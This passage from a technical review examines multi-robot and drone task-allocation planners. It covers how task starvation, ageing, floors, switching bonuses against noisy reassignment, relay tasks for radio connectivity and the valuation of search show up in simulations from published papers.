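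A constant penalty per minute of delay also means that one task waiting 500 minutes is as bad as ten similar tasks waiting 50 minutes each. A commander who thinks the single long wait is worse needs a penalty per minute that rises as the wait gets longer. If it starts at 5 points a minute and rises by 0.5 every minute, the ten short waits add up to 8,750 points and the single long one to 65,000. So a starved task is partly the result of how someone chose to penalise delay, often without realising it. *UMBRELLA* (2026), a planner for teams of robots, multiplies each task's completion time by its priority and minimises the sum, which amounts to a constant penalty per minute. A score that gives the same points for finishing a task, whenever that happens, puts no penalty on delay.

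Van Mieghem argues that each further minute of delay normally costs more the longer a task has waited. Factories commonly rush orders that have waited too long, even when this breaks their own priority rules, which suggests that their delay costs rise this way. The paper's generalised c-mu rule multiplies the service rate by the current cost of another minute of waiting, so a task's priority rises as it waits.

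The proof that this rule is close to optimal holds for queues running near full capacity, where overload also starves tasks. Li, Gurushankar and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Upon the generalized c-mu rule*, show how the rule can fail at ordinary loads. If a job has no penalty for delay until its deadline and a large one afterwards, the rule gives it priority only once the deadline has passed.

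In *LookAhead*, Gurushankar, Li and colleagues (2026) found the best rule of its type for a single server with two classes of job, one with a rising cost of delay and the other with a constant cost. The rule ranks a job in the rising class by its expected cost at a future time, which is set further ahead when that class is busier. They do not know how far this rule falls short of the best policy of any type. The theory also does not describe a team of drones very well, because the time a drone needs for a task depends on where it starts.

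### Ageing

With ageing, the planner raises a task's value the longer it waits. A task that starts at 5 points and gains 0.5 a minute overtakes a 20-point task after 30 minutes and a 100-point task after 190. Ageing also solves the bridge problem, because at minute 20 the photograph would be worth 15 points instead of 5, and the drone would score more by carrying on than by turning back.

If the 20-point tasks also gain 0.5 points a minute, an inspection outranks only targets that arrived more than 30 minutes after it. This delays the targets less and still ends starvation as long as the drone can keep up with the total work, because only a limited number of targets can be served before any given inspection.

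Thirty minutes may be too long to wait for the crossover. If the points measure the harm done by each minute of delay, and the tasks and loads are those of the single drone above, the rule in *LookAhead* moves the inspection ahead after about 19 minutes, because it counts the harm that delaying the inspection is about to cause. *Clairvoyant* uses a cruder rule that sends a request to the head of the queue once it has waited longer than a set limit, which the paper puts at three times the average wait of a short request.

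Ageing can also replace importance altogether. Combrink, Roselli and Fabian (2025), in *Prioritized Planning for Continuous-time Lifelong Multi-agent Pathfinding*, tested a planner with up to 800 simulated vehicles and an endless stream of tasks. They warn that a careless choice of priorities will starve some tasks, and make each task's priority proportional to the time it has waited. This is fair, but it leaves no way to mark one task as more urgent than another. A high-priority task in an awkward place can still be passed over, because the planner moves on to the next task if it cannot find a collision-free route within its time limit.

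The rate of ageing also has to be chosen. Dahlquist, Saradagi and Nikolakopoulos (2023), in *Reactive Task Allocation for Balanced Servicing of Multiple Task Queues*, add terms for queue length and waiting time to the cost of each assignment, and much of their analysis concerns the balance between the two. Their simulations used a constant of 10,000 for queue length and 100 for waiting time, with a cap of one robot per queue. When they penalised only queue length, the queues settled at a constant length. A queue can do this while one of its tasks is never served, and they treat long waits for single tasks as a separate problem.

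Ageing speeds up the neglected tasks at the expense of the others. With loads of 0.8 for targets and 0.1 for inspections, cutting the average delay for inspections from 500 minutes to 260 raises the average delay for targets from 50 minutes to 80. If there is more work than the drone can do, ageing only changes which tasks are late. It can also give a whole backlog priority at once. Suppose 20 inspections build up during a busy night and all pass 20 points. If targets stay at 20, the drone will then inspect for more than three hours before it deals with another target. A ceiling on the aged weight prevents this for the most important targets, but an inspection that has reached the ceiling can starve again behind them. Weights that keep changing can also make vehicles switch tasks more often.

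Ageing suits tasks that are still useful when done late, such as searching a sector, but it works poorly for enabling tasks such as relays. A relay is useful only while other drones need the link, and the time at which ageing raises its weight above those of other tasks does not depend on when the drones need it.

### Floors and what they cost

Requiring at least one relay drone lowers the six-drone plan's stated score by 3 points but, with the hills in the way, raises its real worth by 30 points.

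If there are no hills, the relay drone would have been worth 8 points as a searcher, so the floor lowers the plan's real value by 8 points. The stated score falls by less because it includes 5 points for the relay. A commander who does not know whether hills will block the signal should want the floor if the chance that they will is above 8 in 38, or about 21 per cent.

The penalty rises as the team loses drones. In the table, the weights and the hills stay the same, and the planner places the remaining drones.

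| Drones left | Stated score lost to the floor | Real worth without the floor | Real worth with the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | 87.5 | 117.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 87.5 | 107.5 |
| 4 | 7.5 | 87.5 | 95 |
| 3 | 15 | 75 | 75 |
| 2 | 20 | 75 | 50 |
| 1 | 45 | 50 | 0 |

With four or more drones, the floor improves the result. With three it makes no difference, and with two or one it makes the result worse, because it takes a drone from target A, which needs no relay. A single remaining drone would be assigned as a relay with no other drone to support. A sensible floor therefore lapses when the team falls below a stated size. That size is best worked out before the mission, because otherwise the planner will keep applying the floor even after half the drones are lost.

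Floors are easier for a commander to understand than ageing because the commander doesn't need to know the other weights. "One drone always relays" means the same thing whatever a target is worth. But several floors together can use up a small team, and then the score has little effect on the allocation.

### When to leave a task undone

If the vehicles cannot do all the work, the c-mu rule picks the right tasks to leave when costs are constant. A task may also lose its value while it waits. Photographing a convoy's position is worth little once the convoy has moved on, and ageing would raise the task's priority just as it became useless.

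Raising the penalty for delay does not always get a task served either. *Mixed Human-Robot Team Surveillance* (2013) calculates how much time to give each task in a surveillance queue when delay reduces the tasks' value. If the penalty is large enough, tasks lose more value than processing them earns, so the best policy gives each of them no time.

Even when it is right to neglect a task, leaving it in the queue is often a mistake. Courier firms that can't fit in a request turn it away or pass it to a competitor, so the customer knows to make other arrangements. The drone planner could likewise display the expected wait next to each task. A commander who saw a 500-minute wait beside an inspection could send a foot patrol instead.

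## Reassignment that never settles, in theory and simulation

The case of the drone that never photographed the bridge involved both a starved task and churn, or repeated reassignment. The drone spent 36 of every 40 minutes on a round trip that achieved nothing. Each recall followed a real event, the appearance of a new target, but a planner can also reassign vehicles when nothing has happened. This can occur when two tasks have nearly equal scores, those scores contain small errors, and the planner ignores what each vehicle is already doing.

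### A tie that noise keeps breaking

Suppose two targets are worth exactly the same to one drone. At every replan, the planner makes a new estimate of each score, with an independent random error of standard deviation σ, and sends the drone to the target with the higher estimate. Each choice is independent of the last, so the drone switches targets at half of all replans on average. The size of σ makes no difference: errors of a thousandth of a point cause as many switches as errors of ten points. With ten equal targets, the drone switches at nine replans in ten.

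A switching bonus adds b points to the task the drone already has, so another target must look better by more than b to win. The difference between two estimates has a standard deviation of √2σ, which gives

P(switch) = 1 − Φ(b / √2σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A bonus of 2√2σ puts the threshold at two standard deviations and cuts pointless switches from 50 per cent of replans to 2.3 per cent. If the planner replans every ten seconds, 180 changes an hour become about eight.

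The threshold also holds back good changes. The last two columns of the table cover a new target that is truly better than the current one by √2σ.

| Bonus | Pointless switches between equal targets, per replan | Chance of taking the better target, per replan | Average replans until the drone takes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 50% | 84% | 1.2 |
| √2σ | 16% | 50% | 2 |
| 2√2σ | 2.3% | 16% | 6.3 |
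| 3√2σ | 0.13% | 2.3% | 44 |

With σ at 5 points, the bonus of 2√2σ is about 14 points, so at any one replan the drone usually doesn't switch to a target that is 7 points better. It eventually does, because the noise in the scores changes at each replan and at some point favors the better target by enough. If the scores were accurate, the drone would never switch to that target. It switches immediately to a target worth 50 points more, with or without noise.

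The bonus is also less effective at preventing switches when many targets are nearly tied, because any one of the rivals can get a favorable estimate by chance. With ten equal targets and a bonus of 2√2σ, the vehicle still switches at about one replan in eight.

Replanning less often also helps, because the drone has time to get closer to one target and break the tie. Suppose the two targets are 10 kilometres away on opposite sides, each loses a point per kilometre of distance from the drone, and σ is still 5. A drone flying at 36 metres per second gives its chosen target a lead of 0.7 points in ten seconds, so at the next replan it holds its course 54 per cent of the time. With a minute between replans, the lead is 4.3 points and the drone holds its course 73 per cent of the time. However, it can then take up to a minute to react to anything new.

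*The Irrational Machine* (Howard, 2025) catalogues the ways a robot on a simple grid can dither, and traces most of them to near-ties, frequent replanning without commitment, and either limited visibility or drifting weights. Even when no sensors are involved, rounding in the computer's arithmetic can tip a tie, and so can the order in which the software stores two equal routes.

One of Howard's loops occurs without any error. The robot always moves to the neighbouring cell with the lowest danger score. From cell A, which scores 0.1, the lowest neighbour is B, at 0.3. From B the lowest neighbour is A, so the robot moves back and forth forever. A small penalty for undoing the last move ends the loop.

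*Eureka* (2026), a paper about software for scientific research, proves in general that if a system switches at a single threshold and the true signal sits on it, an error of any size can force a switch at every step. Separate thresholds for switching up and down prevent this if the gap between them is more than twice the largest error. A very wide gap delays the response to a real change, as a large bonus does.

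### The 2002 munitions

Schumacher's eight munitions churned without sensor noise. Small changes in the calculated path length caused all three of their abandoned attacks.

In a second run, Schumacher and colleagues multiplied the value of a task by 1.05 for the vehicle that already had it. Every munition then kept its target through later replans. The value of an attack is inversely proportional to the vehicle's flight time, so the factor offsets an increase of up to 5 per cent in the calculated flight time, or 30 seconds on a ten-minute flight. The errors in path length were presumably smaller than that.

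The factor applies to attacking, classifying and checking damage, but not to searching. It keeps a munition on a target but not on its search path, so some of the reduction in churning comes from favouring targets over search.

The evidence is one run with the factor and one without it. If the factor had no effect and each of the three incidents was equally likely to fall in either run, all three would fall in the run without it one time in eight. The many randomised runs that Schumacher and colleagues ask for are therefore needed. The paper also gives three targets in the abstract and conclusion but five in its account of the simulation. In both runs the team found, attacked and checked every target, so the harm from churning was limited to wasted fuel and possible gaps in the search.

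A 5 per cent bonus is not a safe default. If the errors are random, it keeps pointless switches to 2.3 per cent of replans only when the standard deviation of the errors is below about 1.8 per cent of the score. If the standard deviation is 10 per cent, the vehicle still changes target at 36 per cent of replans. A percentage bonus also protects low-value tasks least, so 5 per cent would not have helped the bridge drone. The photograph was worth only 4.65 points at that moment, and turning back scored 1.1 points more than carrying on, so the bonus would have had to be about 24 per cent.

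### Noise in what a target is worth

Bertuccelli, Choi and colleagues (2009), in *Real-Time Multi-UAV Task Assignment in Dynamic and Uncertain Environments*, simulated two aircraft and three targets. They added random errors to the targets' scores to represent uncertainty about what each target was. With no remedy for the switching this caused, one aircraft kept moving among the three targets until near the end of its mission. It then settled on target 2, although target 1 was the best choice.

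The likely reason is the same effect that breaks ties in flight. When a score discounts distant tasks, a target scores higher for an aircraft that happens to be closer to it, so an aircraft that wanders for long enough commits to whichever target it has drifted towards. Churning can therefore do lasting damage as well as waste fuel.

When Bertuccelli and colleagues added a bonus for keeping the same task, the aircraft switched only briefly at the start and then went to target 1. In another example with the same numbers of aircraft and targets, the assignment settled on the best plan by the fourth step.

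A bonus holds a vehicle on whichever target looked best first, so these two successes are weaker evidence for the bonus than they seem. If target 1 is better than target 2 by half of √2σ, the aircraft's first choice is wrong 31 per cent of the time. With a bonus of 2√2σ, it then needs about 15 replans on average to correct the mistake. Bertuccelli and colleagues call the work preliminary and leave the size of the bonus to the user.

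They also tried a harder scenario, in which three simulated Predator drones chased vehicles over a map of Baghdad. The vehicles followed GPS tracks recorded from 40 cars in Lubbock, Texas, and the planner received new positions every ten seconds. Bertuccelli and colleagues report that the aircraft's immediate plans did not change much, but they don't say how many changes there were. All the vehicles had equal priority, so which one an aircraft chased next depended largely on distance.

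### A penalty that learns

Choosing a fixed bonus requires some idea of how large the errors are. Alighanbari, Bertuccelli and How had tried to avoid this requirement in *Filter-Embedded UAV Task Assignment Algorithms for Dynamic Environments* (2004). Their planner subtracts points for every change from the previous plan, which is equivalent to giving a bonus for staying. It adjusts the penalty based on past changes, so changing an assignment that keeps flipping loses more points than changing a stable one.

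Alighanbari's doctoral thesis, *Robust and decentralized task assignment algorithms for UAVs* (2007), describes this planner as a filter that rejects noise at frequencies its designer chooses. Any filter works best against errors that change quickly between replans and less well against slower ones.

The reason is easier to see with a simpler filter that averages the last ten estimates of a target's score. If errors of 5 points are independent from one replan to the next, averaging reduces them to about 1.6 points. An error that lasts for 30 replans is barely reduced, because all ten estimates contain it. Averaging over 100 replans would remove most of it, but with a replan every ten seconds, the planner would take about 17 minutes to register a real change fully.

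No filter can avoid this, because a lasting error looks the same in the data as a real change. Persistent misidentifications and enemy decoys cause such errors, which are probably common in war.

The alternative is to choose plans that stay acceptable over a range of possible scores. Alighanbari, Bertuccelli and How (2006), in *A Robust Approach to the UAV Task Assignment Problem*, explain that such plans can be too cautious for long missions, whereas replanning at every update gives the best plan for the current information but risks churning. They combine the two methods, and Alighanbari's doctoral thesis reports that the combination did better than either alone. It is the more promising approach to slow errors, because planning with a margin for error does not require distinguishing a lasting error from a real change.

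### Knowing when to stop replanning

A planner could also stop replanning once it has a plan that no plausible error would overturn. Michael, Wood and colleagues (2020), in *Global Sensitivity Analysis for the Linear Assignment Problem*, work out when that is so for teams in which each vehicle takes at most one task and the planner minimises total distance. One of their examples has three vehicles and three targets, at these distances:

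| | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle 1 | 91 | 33 | 15 |
| Vehicle 2 | 5 | 86 | 92 |
| Vehicle 3 | 85 | 9 | 42 |

The best plan uses the distances 15, 5 and 9, a total of 29. For every pairing of vehicle and target, the method finds how much longer the total becomes if the planner is forced to reverse its decision on that pairing. The smallest increase is 51, from swapping the targets of vehicles 1 and 3. Dividing 51 by six, twice the number of tasks, gives 8.5. If no measured distance is wrong by more than 8.5, the best plan on the measurements is also the best plan in reality.

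The rule is conservative. The swap changes only four of the distances in the sum, so in this example errors of up to 12.75 on every distance would still be harmless.

Once a plan passes the test, changing it can only add distance, provided that the targets don't move and the vehicles fly straight to them. Each kilometre flown shortens the current plan by a kilometre and any other plan by at most that much, so the current plan's advantage never shrinks.

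Michael and colleagues object to switching penalties because they alter the score and can lead to a worse plan. This is true, but a vehicle that stays put for a bonus of b points gives up at most b points. In an exact tie, their own test permits zero error, so it never signals the planner to stop, although either target would do. The test also needs a firm upper limit on the errors, and the error from a misidentified target has no such limit.

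### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent planners still use versions of the 2002 idea. In *LAEI* (2026), a mothership swaps the destinations of two drones only if the swap shortens their combined distance by more than a fixed margin. *Critical Infrastructure Defense Against Aerial Swarms Under Sensing Uncertainty* (2026) adds a switching penalty for defending drones and scores each attacker partly on its predicted threat. Solving the full problem takes too much computation, so the planner in the experiments uses a simpler rule against needless switches.

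Cline, Macaranas and Farzan (2026), in *Progress-Based Fault Detection and Health-Aware Task Allocation for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems*, penalise changes of assignment in a simulated team of four robots with three tasks. The team made few reassignments when replacing faulty robots. The paper lists a test without the penalty among its comparisons but reports no figures for it, so the results do not show how much the penalty contributed.

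Cline and colleagues also make their fault detector wait for several alarms in a row before it marks a robot as faulty. The same method would work for the two equal targets. If the drone switches only after the other target has looked better in five consecutive replans, it switches about once every 62 replans, and the rule doesn't require knowing σ. But the drone would also take five replans to react to a missile launcher.

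*Mission Capability-Aware UAV Swarm Coordination for Autonomous Disaster Response* (2026) describes a planner that moves a drone into a region only when the drones already there cannot provide something the region needs. The planner made about 4 reallocations, compared with 7 for a greedy rule, 9 for a rule based on battery charge, 11 for one based on distance, and 15 for random assignment. The paper attributes part of the difference to a better first assignment, so the counts do not measure the effect of the transfer rule alone.

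Commitment also has a weakness if someone is trying to disrupt the team. *Operational Reliability of Deadline-Constrained Task Assignment* (2025) compares a scheduler that keeps rematching agents to requests with one that holds each match until the pickup is complete or the request expires. Hostile agents can pull honest agents off their tasks by sending changing reports to the rematching scheduler. They can also exploit the scheduler that holds matches by claiming requests and leaving them blocked until they expire.

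Liu and Zhang's rescue drones, whose reassignment counts appear earlier, also have a lock. Once a drone is serving a task or is within a set distance of it, for example 50 metres, no other drone can take the task over. At their simulated speeds of 30 and 50 metres per second, 50 metres is one or two seconds of flight, so the lock mostly applies during the five or six minutes of service. Adding it to a planner that already penalised distance raised completed tasks by 1.2 percentage points and cut messages per completed task from about 100 to 52. In a separate test, removing it left the number of reassignments almost unchanged, so the lock seems to reduce radio traffic without much effect on which drone does which task.

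Liu and Zhang ran each setting 30 times, and the results varied so widely that a single run can establish little. The bundle auction had a median of 660 transfers, but the middle half of its runs ranged from 216 to 1,295 and the worst had 3,186. A simulation with two or eight vehicles can prove that churning happens, show its cause, and show that a remedy can stop it, but it cannot establish how often churning would occur in a different scenario or whether a bonus tuned for one scenario would suit another.

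Simulation results also depend on the noise the programmer chooses, and more runs do not remove that dependence. Independent errors at every replan are easy to simulate, but they are the kind that bonuses and filters handle best.

### Remedies that undo each other

The planner in Liu and Zhang's study penalises a task more the farther it is from where the drone started, which keeps drones in their own areas. Without the penalty, reassignments rose by 38 per cent and wasted travel by 27 per cent. But the penalty also leads drones to neglect distant tasks, so a second rule lifts it for any task that is near its deadline and has no drone. Switching off the second rule lowered the completion rate by 3.6 per cent, but also cut reassignments by 12 per cent and total distance by 16 per cent.

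The rescue rule is a form of ageing, and starting it too early reduces the share of tasks completed. By default, a task becomes an emergency 700 seconds before its deadline. When Liu and Zhang raised this threshold to 1,500 seconds, the share fell from about 0.80 to 0.74. No deadline in that test was longer than 1,200 seconds, so every task was an emergency from the start.

A switching bonus delays the effect of ageing. If a drone gets a bonus of 5 for staying on a 20-point task, an inspection that starts at 5 points and gains 0.5 a minute takes 40 minutes instead of 30 to catch up.

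Ageing works worst for a task that needs a vehicle all the time. In the six-drone example, the sixth drone chooses between searching, worth 8 points, and relaying, worth 5. If the relay task gains 0.5 points for every minute without a drone, its score reaches 8 after six minutes and the drone switches to relaying. This resets the task's waiting time to zero and its score to 5, so the drone returns to searching at the next replan.

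Suppose the planner replans every minute and the relay position is three minutes' flight from the search area. The drone relays for one minute, flies back for three, searches for three, and then leaves again because the relay position has been empty for six minutes. In every ten minutes it spends one relaying, three searching and six in transit. The longest gap in the relay is nine minutes, so a measure of worst idleness would look acceptable, even though the strikes on target B have a radio link for only one minute in ten.

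A switching bonus does not reliably fix this. With a bonus of 4 for a drone's current task, the relay scores 9 once a drone is there, which is higher than the search's 8, so the drone stays. But if the search ages at the same rate as the relay, its score passes 9 after about two minutes and the drone leaves. The search then has the bonus, so the relay's score must reach 12 before the drone returns, which takes 14 minutes. Even without counting flight time, the relay operates for about two minutes in every 16.

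Whether ageing works depends on whether the benefit of a visit lasts after the vehicle leaves. A completed inspection stays complete, while a search stays useful for a time, after which the sector's value as a task can grow again. A radio link ends as soon as the drone leaves, so partial service may have no value.

Satellites that track nearby objects are an intermediate case. Perone and Hays (2026), in *Consensus Based Task Allocation for Angles-Only Local Catalog Maintenance of Satellite Systems*, simulated two satellites watching eight objects, with 100 runs for each setting. No observation is final, because uncertainty about an object's position grows again once the satellite looks away. An older method makes a satellite watch an object for a minimum time and then turn to the one with the greatest uncertainty. Longer minimum times saved fuel but left the position estimates for the other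 objects out of date.

Their replacement lets a satellite switch targets when further watching would add little information, forbids switching while the satellite is still turning towards a target, and favours objects that need less turning. For the same accuracy, it used less fuel than any setting of the minimum time. This works because a satellite can stop watching an object for a while and still have a good estimate of where it is.

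A relay has no such reserve. The planner needs to keep at least one drone on it while other drones need the link. Switching that drone to another task then gains nothing, whatever the weights are, and ageing can be used only for inspections and other tasks that a vehicle can finish.

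## Simulated teams that lose coverage or radio contact

To keep a drone on relay while others need the link, a planner must forecast when and where they will need it. A group at MIT built such a forecast into the consensus-based bundle algorithm (CBBA), an auction in which vehicles bid for tasks. The auction relies on a connected radio network, and Ponda, Huber and colleagues (2011), in *Avoid communication outages in decentralized planning*, proposed repairing breaks in the network by adding relay tasks to the auction. Kopeikin (2012), in *Dynamic Mission Planning for Communication Control in Multiple Unmanned Aircraft Teams*, describes and tests the resulting planner, CBBA with Relays.

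### How the planner predicts and repairs a break

In Kopeikin's missions, small aircraft fly to survey points and send data back to a base. The team earns points for a task only while the data reaches the base, and it loses points for flying.

Planning repeats until the plan stops changing. The ordinary auction first gives every aircraft a list of tasks with start times. For each of its tasks, an aircraft then calculates where the other working aircraft will be when the task starts, and whether a chain of radio links will connect the aircraft to the base. The simplest version assumes a link between any two aircraft within a fixed distance. If there is no chain, the aircraft adds enough relay tasks to bridge the gap, each with a position, a time window and a value, and the team holds the auction again. If no aircraft takes a relay task, the aircraft that added it may drop the task that depended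 on it. If it does, it cannot bid for the dropped task again in the same round of planning.

The aircraft drops the task only with some probability. If dropping it were certain, two aircraft that had each chosen an out-of-range task could both drop theirs, take each other's and be cut off again.

A relay's value is based on the points that the tasks depending on it are expected to earn. Because this value is calculated from the current plan, it changes when the plan does, unlike any fixed weight in the six-drone example.

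### What dropping tasks costs

A simpler planner makes the same forecast but drops any task that would break the network instead of creating relays. Kopeikin illustrates the difference with five aircraft and five tasks. The plain auction sends two aircraft out of range, where they burn fuel and earn nothing. Dropping tasks keeps every aircraft in contact but leaves two unused. With relays, one aircraft gives up its task to serve as a link, and the team reaches the more valuable tasks farther out.

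In simulations and in tests with six ground robots, dropping tasks scored only marginally better than ignoring the network, and using relays scored highest. Kopeikin shows these gaps in charts and describes them in words, but gives no numerical values. The ranking is the same in the six-drone example. If the planner cannot use relays and drops B and search because their links would fail, it sends all six drones to A. This recovers only about a third of the 30 points lost by ignoring the hills.

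Kopeikin also tested the three planners outdoors with three quadrotors, flying one ten-minute mission per planner, and got the same ranking. Ponda, Johnson and colleagues (2011) report in *Real-time dynamic planning to maintain network connectivity* that relays improved performance, but the flights appear to be the same ones, so their paper is not a second confirmation. One flight per planner is also very little evidence. In a later series of flights, one planner scored higher than in a simulation of the same mission because small differences in position changed the bids and therefore the routes. Kopeikin concludes that such experiments need repeated trials.

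The missions also favoured relays. In the first flights, tasks in a zone beyond radio range of the base were worth 7.5 to 10 times as much as the others. If each relay serves one working aircraft, a distant task must be worth more than twice as much as a near one for the pair to do better than two aircraft working near the base, before counting the extra flying. If every task had been worth the same and there had been enough work near the base, using relays would not have increased the total value of the tasks completed.

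Choi, Ponda and colleagues (2011), in *Ensuring Network Connectivity for Decentralized Planning in Dynamic Environments*, say that using underused vehicles as relays improves the network without limiting what the others can do. This is true only when the team has vehicles to spare. In Kopeikin's simulations, where 20 new tasks appeared every minute for six aircraft, the team completed fewer tasks when it used relays, but scored higher because the tasks it completed were worth more.

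### Paying too much for a relay

To test how much a relay should be worth, Kopeikin multiplied its calculated value by factors between 0 and 4 and simulated 30 missions with each factor. The factor affected only the bidding, and the final score still counted only the data delivered, minus a penalty for flying. The experiment therefore shows what happens when the planner's weights differ from what the mission is worth.

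With a factor of 0, relaying had no value for any aircraft, and the team did many low-value tasks near the base. The score was highest at a factor of 1, which left the relay's calculated value unchanged. Between 1 and 2, the aircraft did tasks of even higher value, but so few of them that the total score fell.

When relays had a weight above 2, the aircraft abandoned their existing plans in order to take a relay. But the planner had created that relay to support the plans they abandoned, so it then deleted the relay. After several rounds of this, the rule that prevents endless loops excluded most plans with relays, and the team went back to doing more tasks of lower value. A weight that was too high therefore also left the team with few relays, although raising the weight is the obvious remedy for a starved task.

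A planner that rewards robots for being available to help has a similar difficulty. *Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Robot Task Allocation With Strongly Coupled Inter-Robot Rewards* (Rossano, Lim and How, 2025) considers a disaster in which search robots may meet rubble that only larger support robots can clear. The support robots normally repair infrastructure, which is worth less. When a search robot falls behind its expected progress, the planner raises the value of repairs near it, so that help is close by if the search fails.

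When support robots are valued individually, all of them may stay close to a search that needs only one. Suppose a search is worth 100 points and has a 30 per cent chance of needing help. Three support robots can each do a repair worth 5 points nearby or one worth 15 points farther away. Considered alone, each robot has an expected gain of 35 points nearby and 15 farther away, so all three stay close and the team's expected total is 45. The total would be 65 if one stayed close and the other two went farther away.

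Rossano and colleagues avoid this by having each robot bid the amount its choice would add to the team's total reward. The second robot to stay close then adds only 5 points, so it takes the distant repair. They also warn that if robots bid only on their own rewards, the assignments can keep changing indefinitely, and that freezing the bids to stop this makes the plan worse. Rewarding what a task makes possible can therefore cause vehicles to cluster and keep switching tasks if several of them count the same benefit.

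### When the forecast of the network is wrong

The fixed-distance version of CBBA with Relays assumes that any number of aircraft can share a link, but several video streams can overload it. In *Multi-UAV Network Control through Dynamic Task Allocation*, Kopeikin, Ponda and colleagues compared that version with one that calculates how much data each link can carry. They simulated teams of 2 to 10 aircraft and ran 30 missions for each team size.

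With few aircraft, the two versions scored about the same. As the team grew, the fixed-distance version attempted more tasks and more valuable ones, but it counted their value even when the network could not carry their data. With ten aircraft, the network supported the tasks only 38.6 per cent of the time on average. The version that planned for data capacity never averaged below 98.4 per cent, and it scored much higher in large teams. Both versions used the same task weights, so a better choice of weights would not have helped.

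Even the better version checks the network only when tasks start. The remaining failures occur because aircraft flying between tasks can change the route that data takes and overload a link the plan relied on.

These aircraft can also drift out of contact with the team. The auction needs their bids, but the mission score counts only data that reaches the base. Teams that planned only for data spent a significant amount of time split into groups. Kopeikin and colleagues added a rule that idle and travelling aircraft must fly back towards the network if a link is about to fail. The aircraft then stayed connected at least 98.2 per cent of the time, but the mission score fell, so a commander who looked only at the score would have switched the rule off.

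Random fading of radio signals makes the same conflict sharper. Kopeikin set the planner to require between 50 and 99 per cent confidence that each planned link would hold. Higher confidence kept the network more reliable but confined the team to fewer, less valuable tasks near the base. The mission score peaked at 80 per cent confidence. At that setting, the planner accepts up to a one-in-five chance that a link will fail. A message that must cross two links with that chance of failure gets through only 64 per cent of the time if the links fail independently. This may be acceptable for survey video, but not for an order to stop a strike.

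Timing caused more trouble in the outdoor flights. In one mission, an aircraft reached and finished its task early and left, which cut off another aircraft that depended on its position. Kopeikin then made the aircraft wait for their scheduled start times. Later, headwinds delayed them, tasks that the planner had expected to run one after the other overlapped, and links overloaded three times. On another flight, one aircraft went out to relay for another that arrived too late to start its task, so both trips were wasted. All these flights used a simulated radio network, so they tested the planner against wind and delay but not real radio.

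### Putting a price on search

A target that nobody has found yet does not appear in the planner's score. Schumacher, Chandler and Rasmussen had to account for this in the planner for their search munitions. Each known target can draw two munitions, so if searching had scored nothing, four known targets could have taken all eight munitions off the search.

Schumacher and colleagues therefore set the value of search by hand. They made it proportional to the flight time left, so that it equalled the value of the best type of target at the maximum of 30 minutes. They set the probability of destroying a target at 0.9 and allowed attacks only when the probability of correct identification was at least 0.9. The table compares search with an attack by the closest munition on targets worth 10 and 7 points, when the probability of correct identification is 0.9.

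| Flight time left | Search | Attack on a 10-point target | Attack on a 7-point target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 10 | 8.1 | 5.7 |
| 20 minutes | 6.7 | 8.1 | 5.7 |
| 15 minutes | 5 | 8.1 | 5.7 |

At these values, a munition with a full tank keeps searching even right beside a top target. Attacking the 10-point target scores higher than searching only after almost six minutes, and attacking the 7-point target only after 13. This does not quite match the stated intention of giving the highest value to killing a target of the best type. The problem did not appear in the simulation because the simulation began with 15 minutes of flight time left, when attacking either target already scored higher than searching.

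Schumacher and colleagues acknowledge that sending munitions to other tasks could leave targets undiscovered. They say that this did not happen in their example, that they did not try to compensate for it, and that search is a complex subject beyond the scope of the paper. The formula gives search some protection, but the amount depends on fuel rather than on how much ground remains unsearched. A munition scores as much for flying over a strip that another has already covered as for flying over new ground, and abandoning search lowers the score least late in the flight, even if half the area is still unseen.

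Dunkel (2002), in *Investigation of Cooperative Behavior in Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions*, a US Air Force thesis, varied weights on the munitions' choices in simulation and fitted a curve to the results to find the best settings. One weight set the value of continued search against attack, and another set the value of low-priority targets against high-priority ones. Dunkel then compared munitions that did not cooperate with ones that cooperated only in attacks and ones that cooperated in both identifying and attacking targets.

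Munitions that cooperated only in attacks generally attacked and killed fewer targets than munitions that did not cooperate at all. A likely reason is that a munition called to a known target stops looking for new ones. With Schumacher's kill probability of 0.9, a second munition sent to the same target adds only 0.09 expected kills. That munition would do better to keep searching if it had more than a one-in-ten chance of finding another target to attack.

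Teams that also cooperated in identification killed fewer targets than the alternatives when munitions would attack fewer than about 0.005 false targets per square kilometre. They killed more than the alternatives as that rate rose, mainly because a second look prevented attacks on the wrong objects.

Dunkel's first results did not show the expected behaviour, which Dunkel attributed to a poor choice of what to optimise. Dunkel then changed the experiments and got "more desirable results". The change may well have been right, but it weakens the evidence, because expectations about how the munitions should behave influenced which experiment to trust. It also shows that formal tuning still requires judgement, because someone has to choose the quantity to maximise.

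### A task with no robots

Coverage can also fail in a team that has no central planner and no score to maximise. *Analysis and control of agreement and disagreement opinion cascades* (Franci, Bizyaeva and colleagues, 2021) models robots that choose tasks by exchanging "opinions", numbers that represent how strongly each robot favours each task. A robot's opinion of a task rises with the task's priority and falls as more of its neighbours favour that task.

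Franci and colleagues simulated 12 robots, each in contact with three others, and three tasks with priorities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. A proportional split would give the tasks 3.6, 3.6 and 4.8 robots. Across 100 runs with small random differences at the start, the highest-priority task drew the most robots on average, and the number it drew varied least. But in some runs one of the other two tasks got no robots, which they call "clearly an undesirable situation in practice".

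One possible cause is how the robots count their neighbours. Each robot's three scores add up to zero, so a robot can favour two tasks at once, for example with scores of 0.3, 0.4 and −0.7. Its neighbours then treat both of the first two tasks as partly covered, although the robot will do only the second. If enough robots have scores like these, the first task can appear covered when no robot is doing it.

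This failure is closer to the solver faults that scoring the commander's preferred plan can reveal than to an unintended optimum, because the model does not search for the best plan. A planner that measured how closely the team matched the priorities would have given a low score to a plan that left the task empty.

Franci and colleagues then tried a remedy in which the robots stay uncommitted until one of them detects that the top task has become more urgent. Its reaction can spread through the team and start the allocation. The result depended on where that robot sat in the radio network:

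| Extra urgency detected, on top of 0.4 | Detecting robot in the most influential position | Detecting robot in the least influential position |
|---|---|---|
| about 0.13 | no robot takes a task | no robot takes a task |
| about 0.25 | robots split roughly by priority | no robot takes a task |
| about 0.5 | robots split roughly by priority | too many robots on the top task |

An extra urgency of 0.25 in the most influential position removed all variation in the number of robots on the top task and greatly reduced it for the other two. When the extra urgency was in the least influential position, the same team either did nothing or massed on the top task. Every robot had three neighbours, so counting links would not have shown which position was better.

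### Long waits behind balanced queues

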